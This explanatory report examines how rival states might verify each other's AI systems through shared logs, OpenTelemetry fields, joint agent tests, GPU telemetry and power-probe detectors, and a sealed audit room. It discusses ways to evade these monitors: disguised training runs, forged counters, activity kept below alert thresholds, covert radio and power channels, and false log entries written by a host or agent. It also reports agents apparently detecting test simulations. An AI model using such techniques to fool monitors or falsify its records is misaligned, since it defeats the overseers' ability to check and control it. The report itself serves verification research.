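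A European standard, EN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and adds what EU law needs, including provisions for remote biometric identification, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. In June 2026 it was still at an earlier drafting stage than the international standard. iTeh listed June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before the first EU logging duties begin.

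### OpenTelemetry's field names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the names of telemetry fields, so that one company's software can read another's records. Its conventions for generative AI are much more specific than the EU's rules. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the tool called, the instructions passed to the tool, the result it returned and the conversation the record belongs to. The conventions define only the content and format of the records, so the operator decides where to store them and for how long.

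Few of the fields are compulsory. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every record of an agent's run to name the type of operation and the provider, but requires some other fields, such as the model's name, only when the information is available. The software records messages only if the operator switches that option on, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages, tool instructions and results may contain sensitive information.

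The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. Some field names have changed, and OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing software to keep using the old version by default. Two systems could therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and still produce logs that do not match.

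Even the provider field may be wrong, because the recording software infers it. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so an entry may name OpenAI when another company's model gave the answer. Such errors are accidental, but none of these formats prevents the host or the agent itself from deliberately writing a false entry.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have come closest to comparing AI behaviour by a common method in three joint tests. A network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran them. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)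 reports that the second test measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are systems that plan a task and use tools to carry it out. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China took part.

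*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in two halves. In one half, Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved. For each task, the testers kept the request, every tool call with the agent's stated reasoning, and the final answer. Reviewers from the participating institutes then marked each session as a pass or a fail. The larger model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 per cent.

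In the other half, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two models, E and F, hacking puzzles that required finding a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle. The testers then varied the set-up to see how much it affected the results.

| What differed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The set of puzzles | In one series of runs, Model E solved 67.5 per cent of attempts on the easier set and 10.5 per cent on the harder one |
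| Temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random | Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on the easier set by about 39 per cent; Model F was much less sensitive |
| The wording of the instructions | Scores on the easier set fell by up to six percentage points, but the overall effect was not statistically significant |
| The tools available | Removing one tool slightly lowered scores, because the agents usually found a way round |
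| The limit on how much text an agent could process | Doubling it made almost no difference |
| Repeated attempts | Each model solved about half of the easier puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others |

Faults in the test computers also distorted the results. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which alone caused four failures in ten attempts.

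UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that earlier rounds showed small changes in method can have a large impact. In the third round's hacking tests, however, most of the settings hardly mattered. The testers learned which ones did only by trying them, and a state that receives a rival's log cannot do that. The log would therefore need to record the settings too, and OpenTelemetry already has a field for one of them, temperature.

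The British summary also swaps the two models, attributing the decline at higher temperatures to Model F. Friendly governments can make such an error even when they have nothing to hide, so rivals should expect errors in each other's summaries.

The exercises also compared how agents behaved in tests, and some agents appeared to detect that they were in a simulation. An institute can give every model the same test, but it cannot learn from the results what a rival's system did in real use.

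### A session in six fields

The following invented log describes half an hour's work by the flaw-finding system on its owner's network, HOME-17.

| Time | Model | Tool | Target | Outcome | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | finder-3.1 | Network scanner | HOME-17 | 212 machines replied | Officer 40, 13:55 |
| 14:09:41 | finder-3.1 | Code reader | Mail software, version 8.2 | Possible flaw found | None |
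| 14:31:07 | finder-3.1 | Attack tester | Isolated copy of the mail software | Flaw confirmed | Officer 40, 14:30 |
| 14:33:52 | finder-3.1 | Repair desk | HOME-17 engineers | Ticket 5521 opened | None |

Every field that would reassure a rival would also give something away.

| Field | What it would tell a rival | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How often the system runs, and whether an entry matches a probe that the rival's own equipment recorded | Working hours, and any surge of activity before an operation |
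| Model | Whether the declared version did the work, if a hash ties the name to particular weights | How often the host upgrades, and how many specialised models it has |
| Tool | Whether the system only read code or also attacked something | What the host's toolkit can do |
| Target | Whether the system stayed on its owner's networks | A map of those networks and the software they depend on |
| Outcome | Whether a discovery led to a repair | Flaws that the host has not yet fixed |
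| Human approval | Which steps a person authorised, and how long before they happened | Who holds authority, and which steps run unsupervised |

The target is the most useful field for judging whether the work was defensive, and probably the most dangerous to reveal. Removing it would protect the host, but the rival could no longer tell whether a scan was aimed at domestic or foreign systems.

The repair ticket is the strongest sign of defensive intent in this log, but it is weaker than it looks. If the rival runs the same mail software, a host planning an attack would produce the same first three entries. It would also have every reason to open the ticket, because repairing its own copy protects it from the flaw while leaving the rival's copy vulnerable.

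OpenTelemetry could supply most of this table. It has fields for the model, the tool and the result, and the target would appear among the instructions passed to the tool. It has no standard field for human approval, so the two states would have to define one and agree on what counts as approval, since Officer 40's decision at 13:55 might cover one scan or everything the system did that afternoon.

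### Transcripts as training material

The table is a summary. Its second entry, for example, condenses a full transcript of how the system read the code, which ideas it rejected and how it recognised the flaw. An analyst could use this transcript to check that the entry is fair, but an engineer could also use it to train a competing model.

In a technique called distillation, an imitator collects requests and a stronger model's responses to them, then trains its own model to respond the same way, without needing the original weights or code. Transcripts of an agent's work would be particularly valuable for this because they show every step of a difficult job as well as the answer. A state that shared its logs could therefore pass on much of its model's skill even if it refused to share the model's internals.

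The United States and China, the two states most likely to consider such an exchange, are already in a dispute over distillation. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models in this way. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware, and China called the accusation groundless. The United States is unlikely to reassure China by giving it the kind of material it accuses Chinese firms of taking.

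Transcripts also expose the people who use a system. A commercial model's logs contain customers' private messages, and a ministry's logs contain its officers' orders. The host can remove names and other identifying details, which the ISO/IEC draft calls de-identification. This works fairly well for customers but badly for the flaw-finding system, because the rival mainly wants to know the target's identity.

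### Logs, counts, alerts and yes-or-no answers

The host can share less by sending something derived from the log. Here are four versions of the same invented month.

| Form | What the rival receives | What the host gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Every entry with its transcript | Networks, flaws, methods and training material |
| Counts | 1,240 scans, none of them foreign; 37 flaws confirmed; 35 repair tickets | The pace of work, and the fact that two flaws have no ticket |
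| Threshold alert | A message only if a scan leaves the declared networks | An embarrassing failure, if one occurs |
| Yes-or-no answer | "Yes" to the question "Did every scan stay on the declared networks?" | Almost nothing |

With the raw log, the rival can check whether the entries fit together. It can see whether approval came before each attack test, whether each flaw led to a ticket, and whether the logged times match probes of its own networks. A host that wanted to hide one scan would have to make the surrounding entries consistent with the false record.

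A rival that receives only counts can make almost none of these checks and can judge only whether the numbers are plausible. If the host relabels one foreign scan as domestic, for example, the total is still 1,240. If the host sends counts too often, they can also reveal more than it intended. When a daily count rises from 36 flaws to 37, the rival learns which day the system found another flaw.

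Alerts sent only when an incident crosses a set threshold work better for accidents than for deception. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Such a message could prevent a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But when no alert arrives, the other government can't tell whether nothing happened, the host failed to notice, or the host noticed and said nothing. The host also knows the threshold, so it can keep a hostile operation just below it.

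A program can read the full log inside the host's facility and release only a yes-or-no answer, much as an information barrier in a warhead inspection shows the inspector only a light. As in warhead inspections, both states have to trust the program and agree on the question beforehand.

The question must also be one that a simple program can answer. A program can check whether each target is on a list of declared networks, but deciding whether a session was defensive takes judgement. The states might use an AI model as the judge, but the joint tests suggest that this would be unreliable. Seah and colleagues had two models mark sessions that the human reviewers also marked. The models disagreed with the humans about whether a session passed in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the language. In one task, the models classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts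 as harmless. Even at a 15 per cent disagreement rate, 1,000 sessions a month would produce about 150 disputed verdicts.

The errors might not affect both states equally. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but both AI judges were stricter than the reviewers for Mandarin Chinese. The samples were too small to show that this would happen again. Still, two governments that used the same judge on American and Chinese logs would need to rule out this difference first, because otherwise the side with the worse score could reasonably blame the judge.

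For a first exchange, monthly counts are probably the best compromise, provided the host also shares a hash of each log entry so that it cannot rewrite the entries if the rival later questions a figure. The counts should cover only what a simple program can check, such as how many targets were on the declared list. They should also be broad enough to hide individual discoveries. For example, the host might report the number of scans but not the number of unrepaired flaws.

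## Telling training from use by measuring the chips

A state that won't share a log of its AI system's work might still let a rival see readings of its chips' power, temperature and memory use, which contain no requests or outputs. In 2026 several research teams tested whether such readings can at least distinguish training a model from running it (inference).

The difference between training and use would matter to the two states with flaw-finding systems. If each declares that its system is finished and in use, signs of training on the machines that run a system would suggest that its owner is altering it or building another one.

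### Why training leaves a trace

Most AI computing runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. During inference, a GPU sends data through the model in one direction to produce an output, a process called the forward pass. Training starts with the same forward pass. The GPU then works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error in the output (the backward pass) and adjusts the weights to reduce that error (the weight update).

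The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so a full training step on a batch of text takes about three times as much as the forward pass alone. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no disguise can remove this extra calculation. An operator can spread the energy use over time or train less, but training has to change the model's weights.

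However, an inspector can't tell training from use by the power bill alone, because the inspector doesn't know how much text the GPU has processed. A busy inference service can use as much energy as a training run. Rahman and Tajdari also tried to recognise training from the ratio of calculation to memory traffic. Of 286 non-training set-ups on one type of GPU, 101 had ratios within the range typical of training. Their detector therefore relies heavily on how the readings change from moment to moment.

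Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update distinguishes training from use more than anything else does. They expect memory speed, rather than calculation, to limit this step, so the GPU briefly draws less current, and the dip has its own mix of frequencies. Training on many GPUs also has a rhythm, because the GPUs all calculate and then exchange results about once a second.

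### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used counters that NVIDIA, the American company that makes most AI chips, builds into its GPUs. The nine counters measure how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the GPU.

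The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the large cards in data centres. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, scientific calculations, video processing and idle chips. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

They then built a detector from a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It classified each half-minute window of readings as training or other work. On runs the researchers had not used to build it, it was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It correctly labelled 98.9 per cent of the training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the other work as training (its false-positive rate). Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy.

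When the researchers left one GPU model out of the detector's training data and then tested the detector on it, accuracy on undisguised work was still at least 99.4 per cent. But all the hardware came from NVIDIA, and no run used more than eight GPUs, far fewer than it takes to train a leading AI model. An exchange between the United States and China would probably have to include chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which the study did not test.

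The 98.2 per cent figure includes disguised runs, but the detector's training data usually contained other runs with the same disguise. To test it against new disguises, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds, in each of which they devised disguises to defeat the current detector and then retrained it.

| Round | Detection before retraining | After retraining on the same disguises | After retraining on other disguises only |
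|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, attacker has studied the detector | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The last column comes closest to a real inspection, in which the host may use a disguise the inspector has never seen. Average accuracy across the kinds of disguise was 95.2 per cent against attackers without inside knowledge, and 92.2 per cent when attackers who had studied the detector were included. The worst result was about 43 per cent, where the detector missed more than half of the training.

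These averages overstate how well the detector would work against a state that wants to hide training, because that state will choose the disguise that works best. Even with one disguise that required no inside knowledge, the detector recognised training only 59 per cent of the time. But it recognised training spread across several GPUs at least 99.6 per cent of the time, and nobody can train a large model on one GPU. The 43 per cent result was for a light form of retraining that changes only a small share of a model's weights. The method is therefore more promising for finding a big new model in training than small changes to an existing one.

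### A detector that both sides can examine

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the detector. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a post from August 2026, objects that rival states would not need to steal the detector. Each side would insist on inspecting it before accepting the results, as both sides did with the information barrier in warhead inspections, so an attacker would normally know the detector.

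The objection is sound, so the range of 43 to 87 per cent is a better guide for rival states than the average of 95 per cent. A fixed agreement would also make the detector harder to update. Rahman and Tajdari could retrain theirs after every round, but two governments might need months to approve a new version, and the table shows how poorly an old version can perform against new disguises.

The post proposes publishing the method but keeping secret when measurements are taken and which samples are chosen. The host would know how the detector works but not when to disguise its training. Similar uncertainty made forging missile telemetry risky, but here it would do little against a host that disguised its training all the time and accepted the drawbacks.

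Economic pressure may not stop such a host. According to the post, a high cost deters a profit-seeking company, but someone preparing for catastrophic misuse can pay it and wait. Governments could also decide that a secret military model is worth the extra expense.

### Three guarantees that present chips lack

The detector is useful only if the readings are genuine. When the monitored operator owns the hardware, Rahman and Tajdari's result depends on three guarantees.

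1. The monitoring program must read the counters by a route that the operator cannot tamper with.
2. The GPU must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, and the system must reject old readings that someone sends again.
3. The machine must check, when it starts, that the monitoring software is the agreed version, so that the operator can't replace it with one that labels everything as inference.

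The signatures would do the same job as those on seismic data, but current GPUs do not provide this protection. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100, one of NVIDIA's high-end data-centre chips, has no sealed log of its use. Someone who controls the computer around the chip can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

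Rahman also acknowledged this weakness in a Manifund funding application, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*. He wrote that flaws in NVIDIA's software, or in any operating system running beside the AI, could let an evader insert false readings. He planned to add physical sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors.

The problem is smaller when a customer rents GPUs from a cloud company. The customer controls its own programs, while the cloud company controls the machine and can read the counters directly. A government could use this arrangement to detect undeclared training by cloud customers. The arrangement would not help rival states monitor each other, because the cloud company may be working with the host government.

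A separate power reading can help expose deception. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer connected to an ordinary smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with the GPU's own. The two were closely related for undisguised work, and during AI and scientific work the whole computer used 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU's reading. With several of the disguises, this gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts because the plug measured extra activity elsewhere in the computer that the GPU counters did not show.

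### A probe around the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, instead of using the GPU's own counters. The probe picks up the magnetic field produced by the current, and they sampled its output 10 million times a second. An auditor could own and install such a probe, and the host could not change its readings through software.

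The researchers made 930 ordinary five-second recordings of 17 publicly available language models, in training and in inference, and of 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference, using four disguises. To see how the detector would handle a new disguise, they trained it on three and tested it on the fourth. It recognised at least 99 per cent of the training under three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. As in the earlier study, the hardest case involved light retraining.

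The researchers raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that checks for the characteristic dip of the weight update. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because they designed the rule for this disguise after seeing how it defeated the detector. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on ordinary recordings that they had not used to set its threshold.

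| | Built-in counters | External probe |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models | One H200 |
| Readings | Nine types, once a second | Current only, 10 million times a second |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, including 421 disguised | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised |
| Categories | Training or other work | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
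| Disguises not seen before | 92.2% on average over 20 kinds | At least 99% for three kinds out of four |
| Hardest disguise | About 43% | 48–88%; at least 98% with the added rule |
| Who controls the readings | The host, unless the hardware prevents it | The owner of the probe |

Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that the faster probe seems to make evasion considerably harder. The results suggest this, but the two studies used different disguises and sorted the work into different categories. Gargiulo and Kulp also give the earlier detector's average on unseen disguises as 98.2 per cent, while Rahman and Tajdari's own figures for that test are 95.2 and 92.2 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp have yet to show that their results hold on a second GPU.

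The disguises reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent, so a run that normally takes 100 days would take between 139 and about 326. The delay would be a disadvantage for a company racing its competitors, and also for a state, though the state could compensate by using more chips if it had them.

The probe's main drawback is that the auditor needs physical access to the GPU and probably a continuous presence on site, and a large data centre has tens of thousands of GPUs. Someone would also have to protect the probe and its cable from interference. Even then, the host could move the secret work to a GPU without a probe.

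### A meter for the whole building

One power meter on a building's supply would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm of large training runs in a whole data centre's power draw. The rhythm drifts as some chips slow down or overheat, so searching for one fixed frequency soon stops working. They used a sonar method that follows a tone as its pitch changes.

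On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. It needed only two readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one defeated the method, and its strongest version hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows.

Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of runs. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

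These figures need confirmation from a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from one, so they generated the power readings from a mathematical model and chose many of the values for inference themselves. Their method detects any regular cycle, so non-AI work with a similar cycle would set off the alarm, and training without a regular cycle might be missed.

### One alarm in four

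Whether an accuracy of 98 per cent is high enough to justify an accusation depends on how common undeclared training is.

Suppose a data centre has declared that it runs only inference, and the inspecting state uses Rahman and Tajdari's detector to examine 10,000 half-minute windows, 1 per cent of which contain undeclared training.

| What the window contains | Number of windows | Share that sets off an alarm | Alarms |
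|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 100 | 98.9% | 99 |
| Other work | 9,900 | 3.06% | 303 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **402** |

The detector finds almost all the training, but only 99 of its 402 alarms are correct. In about three alarms out of four, the host would be wrongly accused of training. In the experiment, more than 97 per cent of the alarms were correct because well over half of the runs were training. Few declared inference sites would have such a high share of training runs.

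The number of alarms also grows with the size of the site. One GPU takes about three and a half days to produce 10,000 half-minute windows, but a data centre with 10,000 GPUs produces that many in half a minute. Even if it did no training, that data centre would set off about 306 false alarms every half-minute.

An inspector could wait for two alarms in a row from the same GPU. If the detector's errors were independent, 10,000 pairs of windows with the same share of training would give about 98 correct double alarms and 9 false ones. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a job that resembles training in one window will often resemble it in the next. The same harmless program could therefore set off alarms all day.

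Longer observation helps more when the detector uses the extra time to look for a persistent pattern. If Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test were run on 10,000 observations, 1 per cent of which contained training under the strongest disguise, it would produce at least 87 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. About nine in ten alarms would be correct, provided real data centres behave like the simulation.

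The states can also adjust the threshold for an alarm, because Rahman and Tajdari's detector gives a probability of training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator searching for covert training would accept more false alarms in order to miss less. A voluntary exchange is meant to reassure, and hundreds of false alarms would undermine that, so it should probably accept missing more training in order to raise fewer of them. Either way, an alarm should lead to a closer look, with a second instrument if possible, before anyone makes an accusation.

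### Puzzles for a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues asked what an inspector can learn without trusting the host's computer, the GPU or the GPU's counters. They send the GPU puzzles and time the replies. If other work is already using the same part of the chip, the reply arrives late.

They designed four kinds of puzzle. Three make the GPU calculate, and each slows down when other work competes for the same circuits. The fourth tests whether the GPU's fast memory is free. The inspector fills much of that memory with random data, then at unpredictable times sends questions that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there.

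In one trial, the random data took up 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory. When the data was in the computer's slower main memory instead, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer. The researchers also ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU. The model and the test data did not both fit in its memory, so part of the data spilled into the slower memory, and the delay revealed this.

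The memory test uses little power, but it prevents the owner from using most of the GPU's memory. The calculation puzzles leave more memory free but use power continuously and slow the GPU's real work. Both are therefore better suited to GPUs that a state has promised to leave idle than to those it says are running a declared system. A late answer shows that the GPU is busy, but not whether it is training a model or running one.

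Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators, not proof, of how a chip was used. They did not work out how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work, so no calculation like the one above is possible. An added check can identify the model of GPU that answered but cannot tell two GPUs of the same model apart, so a host could answer with a spare one that the inspector doesn't know about.

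### What a power reading gives away

Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as privacy-preserving, because the readings give no access to weights, training data or program code. But the readings can reveal something about the model indirectly. Security researchers call such an unintended source of information a side channel.

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded a data-centre GPU's power and temperature about seven times a second while it ran publicly available models. They used NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring tool, which needs no special privileges. A program they trained on these recordings identified a language model's family with 95 per cent accuracy and an image model's family with 91 per cent. It could also infer design features such as the model's number of layers.

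Chaudhuri and colleagues then used such details to build substitute models. Inputs they designed to fool a substitute image model also fooled the original in more than 93 per cent of cases. Knowing a model's design could thus be useful to a rival state even without the weights.

The experiment does not show that a rival could identify a secret military model. The language models were small by current standards, and the program chose among model families it had already seen. Rahman and Tajdari also took readings less often. Still, both studies used power and temperature, so two states should test what their chosen readings reveal before exchanging them.

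NVIDIA responded to the discovery by telling the researchers that users should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive work. This advice is awkward for anyone who wants to share these readings, because a government would surely consider a system that finds flaws in its networks security-sensitive.

A probe close to the chip could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the designs and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text. *Kraken* (Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier attacks that work close to a GPU by modelling its electromagnetic emissions in more detail. It also shows that emissions from a consumer GPU running a language model leak information at a greater distance. This result is a proof of concept, far short of copying a whole model from outside a data centre.

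A host would therefore be wise not to give a rival the raw signal from a fast probe. It could insist that a sealed processor beside the probe report only "training", "inference" or "other". The processor would be another information barrier, with the same problem of trust.

Slower sampling would also reduce what the probe reveals. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy was still about 95 per cent. But a lower rate would not hide everything, because Chaudhuri and colleagues needed only seven readings a second to identify a model. A building-wide meter probably protects the host better, because it mixes the signals of thousands of GPUs. A rival could still use it to see how active the site is, and perhaps when a major training run begins.

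### A public observatory for chip measurements

Researchers could improve these methods without waiting for governments to exchange anything secret. A researcher who works on such detectors has proposed an open observatory, to which publicly funded computing centres would send readings from their GPUs. Each recording would be labelled with what the GPUs were actually doing. Other researchers could use the collection to test detectors, compare chips and eventually agree on standards.

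The proposal would start in Switzerland, where a public project trained the open language model Apertus on Alps, a cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The model's weights and training data are already public, so a side channel would have less to reveal. Alps could also supply labelled data from large training runs, which the 2026 experiments lacked. The proposal's author hopes Switzerland's neutrality would help the United States and China accept the results.

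The model for the observatory is a volunteer network that monitors Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, its operators published little about the cause. Within roughly two months, volunteers built a network of receivers that tracked the satellites and reported anomalies publicly. They could do so because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone and the European Union publishes their format.

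The author of the proposal raises several objections to it:

- Nobody outside a data centre can pick up GPU readings with a simple receiver. The operator has to record them and choose to publish them.
- Nobody was forging Galileo's signals to deceive the volunteers, whereas the operator of a secret training project might forge its readings.
- Voluntary participation would mostly reveal the activities of organisations that worry nobody.
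- A company or government could point to its participation as proof of openness, then argue that the voluntary scheme makes real verification unnecessary.

The last two are serious, and the author answers them only by giving the observatory a modest aim. It would establish what normal work looks like and show that institutions in different countries can cooperate on measurements, but the author doesn't claim it would catch cheats. The idea is worth trying on those terms. It could, for example, show how often a detector raises false alarms in a working data centre, which governments would need to know before relying on one. Outsiders could use the same data to design better disguises, but rival states would have to assume that the other side can study the detector anyway.

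### The same trace for defence and attack

Even a perfect detector would identify only the class of computation, and the boundaries between classes are not always clear. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another 2026 experiment on a single GPU, tested a detector built using data only from the training of Llama language models. The detector recognised the training of Qwen, a different family, and distinguished it from inference and from the training of an image model. The training of BERT, an older type of language model, fell closer to the boundary. Two states would therefore have to specify which kinds of training their declaration covers, and then check that the detector recognises them.

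A reliable result could support a declaration such as "this site trained no large models in March", which would be of some use to a rival that fears a sudden advance. Such a declaration would be less useful for the flaw-finding system, because its owner might need only light retraining to make it better at attacks, and light retraining was the hardest kind of training to detect in both main experiments.

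The owner could also attack without retraining the system, since the GPUs perform inference whether it scans a domestic network or a foreign one. To learn which network it scanned, the other state would need evidence of the data that entered and left the machines.

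## Sealed records of data-centre traffic, checked by sample

Cankaya's design is meant to let a rival state check the data entering and leaving an AI system without reading them. Network taps would send the inspecting state only hashes of the data, while the host kept the readable records. Months later, the inspecting state could pick some hashes at random, and computers in a sealed room would examine the matching records.

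Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya published the draft to attract criticism from specialists while changes are still cheap.

### One request on its way to a hash

Suppose an officer asks the flaw-finding system to examine the network HOME-17. The request travels along an optical fibre to the servers that run the model, which contain perhaps a few hundred AI chips. The model's reply, an instruction to a scanning program, comes back along the same fibre.

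A splitter on the fibre sends a copy of the light to a tap, which computes a hash for each batch of traffic. The tap does not separate the officer's request from the file transfers and maintenance commands around it. Its circuits do one fixed job and nobody can reprogram them, so an attacker has little to exploit.

The tap sends each hash towards the inspecting state without a time stamp, because the last digits of a time could carry a hidden message. Each state records the arrival time itself. The host also hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results, so it would notice if the tap sent anything other than the correct hash.

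The host then stores the readable traffic and records in an index what the hashes cover, for example that hashes 4,410 to 4,418 cover the reply to request 77. The index is only the host's claim, but an audit can test it. Without an index, the inspecting state would not know whether a hash covered a scan or half of a software update.

The tap signs its hashes so that the host cannot replace them on the way out. The host can recompute a hash but not a signature, because it lacks the tap's key, so signatures could bring back the subliminal channel that Simmons found. The states could prevent this by choosing a signature scheme that allows exactly one valid signature for each message.

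### The audit

The audit takes place inside the host's data centre, so the traffic never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The sealed room holds at least three small computer clusters: one the host trusts, one the inspecting state trusts, and one supplied by a third party. If the inspecting state picks the hashes for request 77, the audit runs as follows.

1. The inspecting state sends the numbers of the hashes into the room over a link that carries light in one direction only.
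2. The host supplies the readable traffic, the matching lines of its index and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each cluster hashes the traffic, compares the result with the original hashes and reassembles the request and the reply.
4. Each cluster runs the declared model on the request again and compares the new reply with the recorded one.
5. Each cluster checks whether the work obeyed the agreed rules, for instance whether the model was an approved one and the use a permitted one.
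6. The clusters compare their verdicts. An answer leaves the room only if they agree.

If every record checked follows the rules, the answer may be only the hashes that passed, and if one doesn't, the answer can identify its hashes without revealing its contents. The room reduces a sensitive measurement to a very short result, as the information barrier does in a warhead inspection.

### Why no shared chip is necessary

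The UK–Norway information barrier was meant to be a single box that both sides could trust. Cankaya considers this approach a dead end for complex electronics. He points to three decades of attempts in nuclear arms control, which succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical impurities in its silicon. The chip's layout stays the same, so the change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

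In his design, each state trusts only its own electronics, and the parts that both must trust contain no electronics. A basic fibre splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together. Either side can examine it under a microscope, or take it to a laboratory without warning and put a spare in its place.

Splitters let each state check the other's devices. When the inspecting state's cluster sends a verdict, the host receives a copy and compares it with the verdict from its own cluster. The host then passes the signal through a gateway that converts the light into electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. The gateway can also release messages in batches or at random moments, so that no information leaks through their timing. Another splitter returns a copy of the cleaned signal to the inspecting state's device, which confirms that the gateway changed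 nothing of substance.

Re-running a large model takes powerful AI chips, which perhaps neither state can fully trust. Each state would therefore supervise the chips with a simple device of its own, which would give them the request but withhold the recorded reply. A sabotaged chip could not copy the reply, so it could pass the check only by doing the computation.

A rigged cluster could still leak a secret by failing on purpose, with a disagreement standing for 1 and an agreement for 0. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating.

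### What the host has to let in

The design relies on control over a building instead of trust in chips. Cameras, sensors or guards would have to continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the tap cables, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Inspectors would examine the glass parts and the seals at random. The host may insist on inspection teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another, since a bribed inspector could bypass most of the technical safeguards.

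The host could also try to bypass the taps. A server can send data by radio, by sound or through tiny variations in the power it draws. The inspecting state would install filters and jammers to suppress these signals, and sensors that raise an alarm if they become suspicious. Cankaya thinks that keeping such hidden traffic below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating it.

That may be too generous for the flaw-finding system. One kilobit per second is 125 characters per second, or nearly 11 million characters a day. That rate is far too low to run a busy AI service in secret, but it is easily enough to send a list of software flaws.

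Almost no leakage is tolerable in the other direction, because the inspecting state's computers in the sealed room handle the host's requests and model weights, and a leak of even a few bits could do damage. The room may need only three racks of equipment, so guarding it closely is practical. But each monitored site would need its own room, and every additional room is another place where something can go wrong. The records could instead go to a few shared rooms, but then they would have to leave the site.

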